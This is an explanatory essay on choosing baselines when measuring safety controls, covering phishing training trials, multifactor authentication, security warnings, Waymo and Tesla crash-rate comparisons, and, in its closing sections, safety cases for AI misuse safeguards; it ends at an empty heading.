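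Many organisations also estimate inherent risk, which is the risk with no controls, and residual risk, which is the risk with controls in place. They typically score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The inherent and residual scores are both judgements, and nobody has seen the company operate without controls, so a drop in the phishing score from 20 to 8 doesn't show that risk fell by 60%. Inherent risk is also the wrong baseline for most decisions, because few of them involve removing every control at once. A company deciding whether to renew its training contract needs to know what the risk would be without the training but with the spam filter and login checks still running.

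### Phishing training measured before and after

Vendors of phishing training usually compare click rates before and after it. KnowBe4 (2026), one of the largest vendors, announced in July that training reduces susceptibility to phishing by 79% in a year. A post on the company's blog the same day, about its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), put the reduction at 87%.

The 87% and 79% reductions come from the same data. The share of employees who fell for a test email was 33.2% before training, 20.1% within 90 days of it and 4.2% after a year. The fall to 4.2% is 87% when measured from 33.2% and 79% when measured from 20.1%, so the press release, which gives 79%, seems to have used employees who had already started training as its baseline.

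The way a vendor counts failures can also inflate the drop. KnowBe4's *2022 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* counted any failure before an employee completed training in the first figure, but only the employee's last test in the one-year figure. Someone with a 10% chance of failing each test has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three, but only a 10% chance of failing the last. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) describes the baseline as an initial simulation, so the company may have fixed this. The one-year group still leaves out people who quit within the year.

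Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed about 1,300 employees of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The click rate fell from 8.5% in January to 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers credit the training. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and some emails were much more convincing than others. One fooled 36% of its recipients, while two fooled nobody.

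Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who clicked once never clicked again, which they attribute to the immediate feedback. Over the year, employees clicked on 5.1% of the emails. Even without learning anything, someone with a constant 5.1% chance of clicking on each email would get through five more emails without clicking 77% of the time.

### Phishing training measured against an untrained group

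The largest recent trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly divided into five groups. Each employee received one test email a month for eight months in 2023. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the email.

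Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. Averaged over the ten emails, the rates were about 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it. After adjustment for the choice of email and other factors, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. In the control group, 31.0% clicked on a message about vacation policy and 1.6% on one about an Outlook password. If the hospital had sent the vacation email first and the password email last, it could have reported a 95% drop in the click rate among people who had received no training from these exercises.

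A small drop in clicks may also do little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. If an attacker emails ten employees and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 77% for untrained employees and 72% for trained ones.

The 1.7 points are an intention-to-treat estimate, so they include the many people who never saw a training page because they never clicked. Those who did see one mostly ignored it. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people in the same groups who hadn't. They may have been more careful to begin with, although people who completed static sessions showed no such advantage.

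The control group had some training, because all employees had to take a yearly security course. An error page after an odd email may also make people suspicious. The trial therefore measured what the training pages added to the yearly course. The course may not have helped much either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar experiment with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They trained people before sending each of them one test email. Tóth and colleagues suggest that earlier trials failed because their training was voluntary, but this training was mandatory. The trained employees clicked slightly more often than the untrained ones.

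| Study | Baseline | Click rate under the baseline | Click rate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4 | Customers' employees before training | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| Tóth and colleagues | The same companies in January | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Ho and colleagues | Random group without training pages | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis | Random group not yet trained | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The last two rows are compatible with each other. Rozema and Davis had only 462 people in their untrained group, so their result is consistent with anything from a fall in the click rate of about 2 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. That range includes a benefit of 1.7 points, but the 29-point fall in KnowBe4's figures is far outside it.

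In an earlier trial, training may have done harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports on a company that showed a voluntary training page to half of its participants after they clicked on a phishing email. In the untrained half, 647 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 801 in the trained half. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), added a baseline group that received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again. According to Ho and colleagues, training brought a small improvement over doing nothing but none over the warning email. A company that could send such an email for almost nothing should use it as the baseline when deciding whether to buy training.

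If a company trains everyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email, it can't tell from its logs how often those people would have clicked again without training. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 campaigns at an American university. Employees who had clicked on one email, and so had seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. A standard method that compares each employee with their own average instead showed a fall of 8.8 percentage points, which the researchers identify as a statistical artefact. After they adjusted for lasting differences between employees, they found that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

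The increase seemed to depend on the page's content. It was about 6.2 points after a plain page, but close to zero after one that combined an emotional message with clear instructions for reporting phishing. The university did not assign these designs at random, so the difference may be partly due to the emails that came with them.

A company with simulation software could run its own trial by withholding training from a random group for a few months. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that the company then publish how many employees it assigned, trained and analysed, as medical trials do, so that readers can tell if it left out a department with bad results.

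### Multifactor authentication

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity in addition to a password, often a code sent to a phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared Microsoft business accounts with and without MFA between April and September 2022.

Microsoft doesn't know about every break-in, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions and confirmed which accounts attackers had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the break-ins the specialists had found, and used that share to scale up the number of confirmed cases.

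| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed compromised accounts | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of all accounts in the group | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The relative risk reduction is 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071, or 99.22%. The absolute reduction is about 10 compromised accounts per 1,000 over the five months. Meyer and colleagues also stress that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure. That figure is less useful because about 99% of accounts without MFA stayed secure too.

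Nobody assigned MFA at random, but selection bias would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. If the accounts with MFA would have had a tenth of the others' risk even without it, their baseline risk would be about 0.1%, and MFA would still have reduced it by 92%. Phishing training needs a randomised trial because its effect is small compared with the differences between emails. For MFA, a rough comparison is enough to establish a large benefit, though not to distinguish a 99% reduction from a 95% one.

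The study gives a separate estimate for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Among 128,000 such accounts, the researchers found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. This is a catch rate, measured without a comparison group that lacked MFA. The paper treats it as a risk reduction, which assumes that every attack would otherwise have succeeded. The assumption makes little difference here, since the reduction would still be about 97% if only half of the attacks would have succeeded without MFA.

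Text messages stopped 98.3% of the attacks, and Microsoft's own authentication app stopped 99.0%. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8% less effective, but they are comparing failure rates of 1.66% and just under 1%.

### Why "99% of compromised accounts lacked MFA" is a different claim

Microsoft had earlier publicised the statistic that 99.9% of compromised accounts did not use MFA. The equivalent figure in the 2022 data is 99.17%. The 99.22% risk reduction instead compares the compromise rates of accounts with and without MFA, and the two figures are close only because about half of the accounts in the study had MFA.

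The share of compromised accounts that lack a control depends on how many accounts overall have it. The table shows that share for a useless control and for one that works as well as MFA did.

| Accounts that have the control | Compromised accounts lacking it, if it does nothing | Compromised accounts lacking it, if it prevents 99.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.2% |

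If only 1% of accounts have a control, 99% of compromised accounts will lack it even if it does nothing. That percentage is informative only when compared with the share of all accounts that lack the control.

The table also shows why the figure fell from 99.9% to 99.17%. Meyer and colleagues report that adoption had grown by more than 400% since 2019. If adoption rose from around 10% of accounts to around 50%, the figure would have dropped by about this much with no change in how well MFA works.

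### Warnings and permission screens

A browser warning works only if people notice it, understand it and turn back. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site and entered their passwords. If a browser recognised 95% of fake banking sites and people reacted as they did in that experiment, it would protect about 45% of the people who opened one, even though an audit of the software would show a 95% detection rate.

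*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, reviews earlier research and finds that users in general dismiss security warnings too often. Some researchers attribute this to misunderstanding of the warning or the technology behind it, and others to habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition. A clearer explanation might reduce misunderstanding, but it can't help someone who no longer reads the message.

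Brain imaging supports the second explanation. Ebert et al. describe research in which activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped as people saw the same warning again and again. People who learn to dismiss one kind of warning may also dismiss similar ones elsewhere. The paid testers who reviewed coding agents' commands also refused fewer dangerous ones as they saw more prompts.

But attention recovers after a break from the warnings, and changing a warning's appearance each time slows the decline. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) summarises research in which warnings that interrupted users and required a decision worked better than passive signs, such as the padlock in the address bar, which users tended to overlook. It also advises against showing warnings in harmless situations, since false alarms lead people to underestimate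 the danger.

Designers can also push people towards approval. Many websites use misleading wording and visual tricks in their cookie banners to get visitors to accept more tracking. These designs partly explain high approval rates on such screens.

Habitual approval therefore depends partly on how the permission screen is designed. A company that wants to replace its screen with an automatic check should measure how people respond to the present screen and also test a better one. Suppose users stop 15% of dangerous requests now and would stop 50% if the screen appeared a tenth as often and explained the consequences. An automatic check that stops 60% would be a large improvement on the present screen but a modest one on the redesigned screen, which might cost much less than the check.

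### When attackers adapt

Attackers change their methods when a control blocks them, so a control's measured catch rate depends on the mix of attacks at the time. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Google's consumer accounts in which login challenges stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. If 950 of 1,000 attacks are automated, 40 are bulk phishing and 10 are targeted, the challenges stop 99.6%. If attackers respond by shifting to 500 automated, 300 bulk phishing and 200 targeted attacks, the challenges stop only 94%, even though they work as well as before against each type.

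Phishing emails can improve in the same way. In Rozema and Davis's experiment, staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones, so a move to harder emails would raise a company's click rate by far more than training lowered it in the San Diego trial. KnowBe4 warns that AI now lets attackers write personalised emails cheaply. Rozema and Davis found some evidence that training helped with the hardest emails, but their untrained group was too small to confirm it.

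Attackers can also leave protected accounts alone and go after others. Suppose attackers break into 20 of 100 similar companies each year. If one company adopts a control that makes it nearly impossible to break into, and the attackers pick another victim instead, that company's risk falls from 20% to almost nothing, but there are still 20 break-ins. If half of the companies adopt the control and the attackers keep up their pace, the other half face a risk of 40%. Someone who compares the two halves will credit the control with preventing 20 break-ins, even though the total hasn't changed. AI developers face a similar problem when the people they refuse turn to another model.

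The rates in Microsoft's study imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without. If the protected accounts would otherwise have had the same risk as the unprotected ones, MFA prevented about 7.5 million compromises. If attackers would have broken into about 7.1 million accounts with or without MFA, it prevented none overall, and without it all accounts would have shared a risk of about 0.49%. In both cases, a single company that turned on MFA lowered its own risk by around 99%.

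Automated attacks are probably much closer to the first case, because a program that tries stolen passwords on every account it can find has no other targets to move to. Displacement is more likely with attackers who have limited time and choose their victims. But as more companies adopt the control, these attackers also run out of easy targets, and the remaining attacks take more effort.

A control can also protect people who don't have it. In 9 of the 17 test emails that Rozema and Davis could analyse, someone reported the message before anyone clicked. In a real attack, the security team could then have deleted it from every inbox, including those of untrained colleagues. If training led to faster reports, a comparison of click rates would understate its benefit, though the experiment found no clear effect of training on reporting.

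A company choosing a control for itself can reasonably use the risk of similar unprotected companies as its baseline. A government deciding whether to require the control needs an estimate of total break-ins with and without the requirement. It could get this estimate by introducing the requirement in some industries before others and counting break-ins across all of them, including those that attackers might target instead.

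## Driverless cars compared with average and with attentive drivers

American police record most crashes that injure someone, and government agencies estimate how far people drive, so researchers can use human crash rates as a baseline for driverless cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and compares their crash record with that of average drivers. In simulations it uses a stricter baseline, a computer model of a driver who is never drunk or distracted.

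### How to build a human crash rate

A driverless taxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. If the company's rate were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average would look more than 70% worse.

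The crash rates being compared must also count the same kinds of crash. Operators of driverless cars have had to report almost any contact to the US government, while human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

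Waymo bases its human crash rate on the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For example, if people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, their average is 3.8. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.8, the rate people would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, the weighting changes its reduction from 21% to 56%.

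Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the human crash rate from police reports by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3, which is a good reason to rely on injuries instead.

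Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers can't control for every difference. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data give only yearly averages, so the comparisons can't adjust for time of day. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. To account for this, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models that have modern safety features. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the recent models. Drivers of the recent models therefore had only about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, which is far too small a difference to explain Waymo's 92%.

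### Waymo's record against the average driver

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from average drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo published in September 2026. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

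| Crashes | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance is a minor concern with these numbers. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because without it the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

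Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where average drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where average drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind while it waits at a light.

There is not yet enough data to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers in these areas are involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six over the total distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in half as many, the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately.

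### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's claim by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. This let them use police records as the human baseline without estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

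Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The human miles came mostly from Los Angeles and Phoenix, but weighting each city by its share of Waymo's driving only changes the 68% to 67%.

The two analyses differ widely on the human crash rate in San Francisco, which Waymo puts at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put at about 1.27. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the gap between them matches the correction for unreported crashes almost exactly. In San Francisco that correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's is weighted most heavily toward the streets where its taxis operate.

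Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the first baseline and 47% below the second. The 47% figure is too low because it compares all of Waymo's injury crashes with only the reported injury crashes of human drivers, many of them on quieter roads. But the 90% figure depends heavily on how Waymo weighted the city's streets.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful check because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. These crashes fell by about as much as injuries did.

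The IIHS study is not entirely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. No other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, so it covers every company that files reports. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but the mix of crash types can't show how often the cars crash.

### Tesla's figures before and after matching

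Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise it constantly. Tesla's safety report for early 2021 gave one crash per 4.19 million miles with Autopilot and cited a US average of one per 484,000 miles. Taken at face value, that is an 88% reduction in crashes per mile.

Tesla's figure includes only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which usually means an impact at about 12 mph or more, while police records include many lesser collisions. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, concluded that Tesla's rate and the national rate are not directly comparable. He instead compared Teslas on Autopilot with manually driven Teslas that had features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

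According to Tesla's figures from mid-2018 to early 2021, its cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot. But about 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles that people drove themselves. In a large study, ordinary drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

Goodall used this ratio to estimate what each rate would be if 28% of the miles were on freeways, as in the national data. For the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate is f, then

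0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is about 22.3, and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. With 28% freeway driving, the combined rate is 38.6. The same steps change the rate for people driving themselves only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter drops from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters the average advantage drops from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot comes out worse.

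Tesla owners were also concentrated among people aged 50 to 70, who crash less than the youngest drivers. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment affects both kinds of Tesla driving equally, so it doesn't change the 10% figure, but it would narrow any gap between Teslas and the general public.

These adjustments are rough. Goodall took the share of freeway driving from a study of 28 cars, mostly around Boston, and counted any road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. The remaining 10% could therefore be larger or could vanish. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla changed its categories in 2021 and revised its past reports to match in January 2022. The calculation therefore applies to the figures Tesla first published.

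### How much better an attentive driver is

The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) estimated the rate without them, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. The volunteers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7% of the driving sampled, but in only 12.3% of the crashes. The crash rate of such a "model driver" is therefore about 33% lower than the average.

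Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Removing distracted driving alone lowers the rate from 2,020 to 1,350 crashes per 100 million miles, while removing drunk driving alone lowers it only to 2,010. The study counts even very minor bumps, and alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes, so a sober driver's advantage is probably greater in those.

The table applies Goodall's 33% to Waymo's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles. This assumes the percentage holds for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, which nobody has tested.

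| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Average driver, police-reported crashes only | 2.56 | 74% lower |
| Model driver | 2.51 | 73% lower |
| Model driver, police-reported crashes only | 1.71 | 61% lower |

A model driver would have to crash 82% less often than the average driver to match Waymo. Such a large reduction seems unlikely for injury crashes as a whole, partly because even a perfect driver gets hit by other drivers.

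### NIEON, a driver who always watches the road

Waymo's model of a good driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone brakes or swerves urgently. The model uses how quickly signs of danger build up, for instance as an oncoming car starts to turn across the road, to predict when a person would react. The simulated driver then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in recorded near-crashes. NIEON always uses the typical response time for an attentive driver, which makes it more consistent than any real driver.

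Waymo doesn't calculate a crash rate for NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and fully attentive. It uses the model in simulated tests before releasing new software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the software must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios, on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injuries. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of Waymo's car and any that happen while it is stopped.

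*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's system with NIEON, using real fatal crashes as test cases. The researchers all work for Waymo. The company first released the study in 2022, so the results apply to its software from that time.

Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the 91 crashes with good enough records. After excluding large vehicles, motorcycles and roads outside Waymo's service, the researchers had 72 crashes, in which they could replace 91 drivers, one at a time, with Waymo's system.

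In 52 of the 91 simulations, Waymo's system replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, for example by running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes by not causing the conflict. In the other 39, it responded to someone else's mistake. Three of these were rear impacts that it could not have prevented, and in 20 it avoided a conflict early, without an emergency manoeuvre. The comparison with NIEON uses the remaining 16.

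| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

All the remaining crashes involved a vehicle turning left across the road. Waymo's system did better than NIEON mainly because it reacted sooner. NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six crashes.

The difference between 75% and 62.5% is only two crashes, so another town's records could easily have shown a tie. NIEON also replaced Waymo's system at the start of each conflict, at the speed Waymo's car was already going. The study therefore compares emergency reactions and can't show whether a careful person would have driven more or less cautiously beforehand.

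### What selecting fatal crashes does to the result

The real drivers avoided none of the 16 crashes because the data include only fatal crashes. Their score of zero therefore doesn't measure how well people drive. Many other drivers must have met the same kind of left turn in Chandler during those ten years and braked in time, but the police have no record of them.

Suppose people faced 1,000 such conflicts and avoided a crash in 984. A system that prevents 12 of the 16 crashes could still be worse than those drivers overall. If it also crashes in 2% of the 984 conflicts that people handled, it adds about 20 crashes to the remaining 4, for a total of 24 instead of 16. A test that uses only the 16 human crashes would miss the added ones, just as a test that uses only difficult mammograms doesn't measure how well a radiologist reads ordinary ones.

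NIEON partly solves the problem because it is tested in the same 16 conflicts as Waymo's system and isn't guaranteed to crash in any of them. It is a fair standard for those conflicts, but it doesn't provide an estimate of crashes per mile. Waymo's road record provides that estimate because it includes any crashes that a person would have avoided.

### Which driver the law uses

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver could make the roads safer overall, but it would be less safe than a careful driver who crashes 33% less often than average.

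British law already holds human drivers to nearly the same standard. Driving below the level expected of a competent and careful driver is an offence, although many drivers fall below it every day without being caught. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, also refers to a competent and careful driver, and it models that driver mathematically. The models separate dangerous situations that such a driver could have prevented from those that nobody could. An automated car has to avoid a crash in the preventable ones.

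How strict the rule is therefore depends on the modelled driver. At 60 km/h, a car covers more than 8 metres in half a second, so if the modelled driver reacts half a second later, more crashes count as unpreventable and the automated car is not required to avoid them. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful these models are. The UN's forum for vehicle rules set mid-2026 as its target for a broader regulation on automated driving.

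Other authorities have set a lower standard or none. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. Any improvement on the average driver would meet that standard. Goodall noted in 2021 that no US federal or state rule banned automated cars whose crash rate exceeded a particular level, although the federal regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk.

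### The dispute over accepting "better than average"

The argument for accepting a small improvement early is that people die while everyone waits for a large one. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

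Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and cars that are 10% safer could replace all driving today. Over ten years they would save 1,000 lives. If cars that are 80% safer will arrive in year ten either way, the country gains nothing by waiting for them. But suppose a few shocking crashes turn the public against the early cars and delay the better ones by two years. In each of those years the country saves 100 lives instead of 800, so the delay leads to 1,400 more deaths, which outweighs the 1,000 lives saved by starting early.

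The case for early acceptance therefore depends on whether early use speeds up or slows down later improvement. Experience on the road can help developers improve the cars, but Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path.

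Supporters of a stricter standard object to counting drunk and reckless driving in the baseline. Goodall writes that a car matching the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same objection in its headline. Teoh and colleagues consider both baselines legitimate but caution that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a driverless car "safe".

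The public seems to want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in which half of those asked about human drivers accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated cars accepted only 0.028. The researchers had given participants figures for existing risk that were far too low, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The finding that people hold machines to a stricter standard is more believable, since no participant was asked about both.

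The benefit also depends on who switches. A car that crashes 20% less often than average protects everyone if it replaces a drunk driver, but someone who drives as well as Goodall's model driver would face about 20% more risk by switching to it. An average-driver standard is enough to reduce total harm if good and bad drivers are equally likely to switch, but if careful drivers switch first, only the stricter standard ensures that harm falls.

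On the evidence so far, the choice between the two standards matters less for Waymo than which trips its taxis replace. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a train adds a car to the road, and with it some risk. At Waymo's present rates, its taxis reduce injury crashes as long as at least 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles that average drivers would have driven, or about 27 if the drivers they replace are as careful as Goodall's. Waymo instead argues that crashes would rise overall only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%, which is the wrong test.

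## Misuse safeguards in a safety case

AI developers have to use tests and models to estimate the risk that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. Such attacks are too rare for developers to estimate the risk from records, as researchers do when they use police crash data to estimate how many crashes a driverless car prevents. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case.

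The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to screen requests and answers, and banning the accounts of users who keep asking for dangerous help.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a system, for instance that the expected harm from misuse of a chatbot is below a stated limit. The developer splits this into narrower claims until each is small enough to test, then presents the evidence and an argument for why it supports the claim.

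Suppose 50 hired testers spend three months trying to get dangerous help from a chatbot, and all fail. This suggests that amateurs will also fail, but only if the testers were at least as skilled and determined as the amateurs and asked for the same kinds of help.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, each safety case covers one use of a system in the conditions where it will run. A case for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, with monitored accounts, therefore doesn't cover the same model released for anyone to download.

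Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that misuse risk is "tolerably low". A developer can show either that the model isn't capable enough to help with misuse, or that it is capable enough but safeguards keep the risk under control.

Claiming that risk is tolerably low requires a limit to compare the residual risk against, while claiming that a safeguard lowered risk requires a baseline. Either claim can be true without the other. A safeguard that cuts expected deaths from 100 a year to 50 reduces risk substantially, but 50 deaths a year may still be intolerable. A chatbot that can provide no more chemistry information than a school textbook poses little risk even if its safeguards do nothing.

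### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also requires the people responsible for a hazard to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that those people may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose an extra monitoring system would cost £3 million a year and prevent £2 million of expected harm. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because £3 million is not grossly disproportionate to £2 million. The company could refuse if the system cost £200 million a year.

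Under this rule, the baseline is the current system, which is compared with the same system plus one more safeguard. A company can't satisfy the rule by showing that its existing safeguards removed 90% of the risk if another cheap measure would remove half of what is left.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP also helps with catastrophes so severe that even a tiny probability seems to make the risk infinite. It is hard to see how, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Before applying ALARP, an assessor would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

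### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most published work on AI safety cases focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one check on those decisions.

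They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. They also object to diagrams that support a claim with test results but give no argument connecting the two.

The critique matters for the choice of baseline. A developer who begins the case just before release can compare the model with and without its safeguards, but it is too late to consider a model trained on different data. A developer who begins earlier can ask how dangerous the model would be if it were trained without the most hazardous material. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can remove all such material, because the training data is so large. But if removing some of it would make the model much less dangerous and only slightly less useful, the resulting model is a more demanding baseline than the original model without safeguards.

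Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods engineers use may not work for systems as unpredictable as AI. They also accept that AI lacks the established standards on which other industries build their safety cases.

### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

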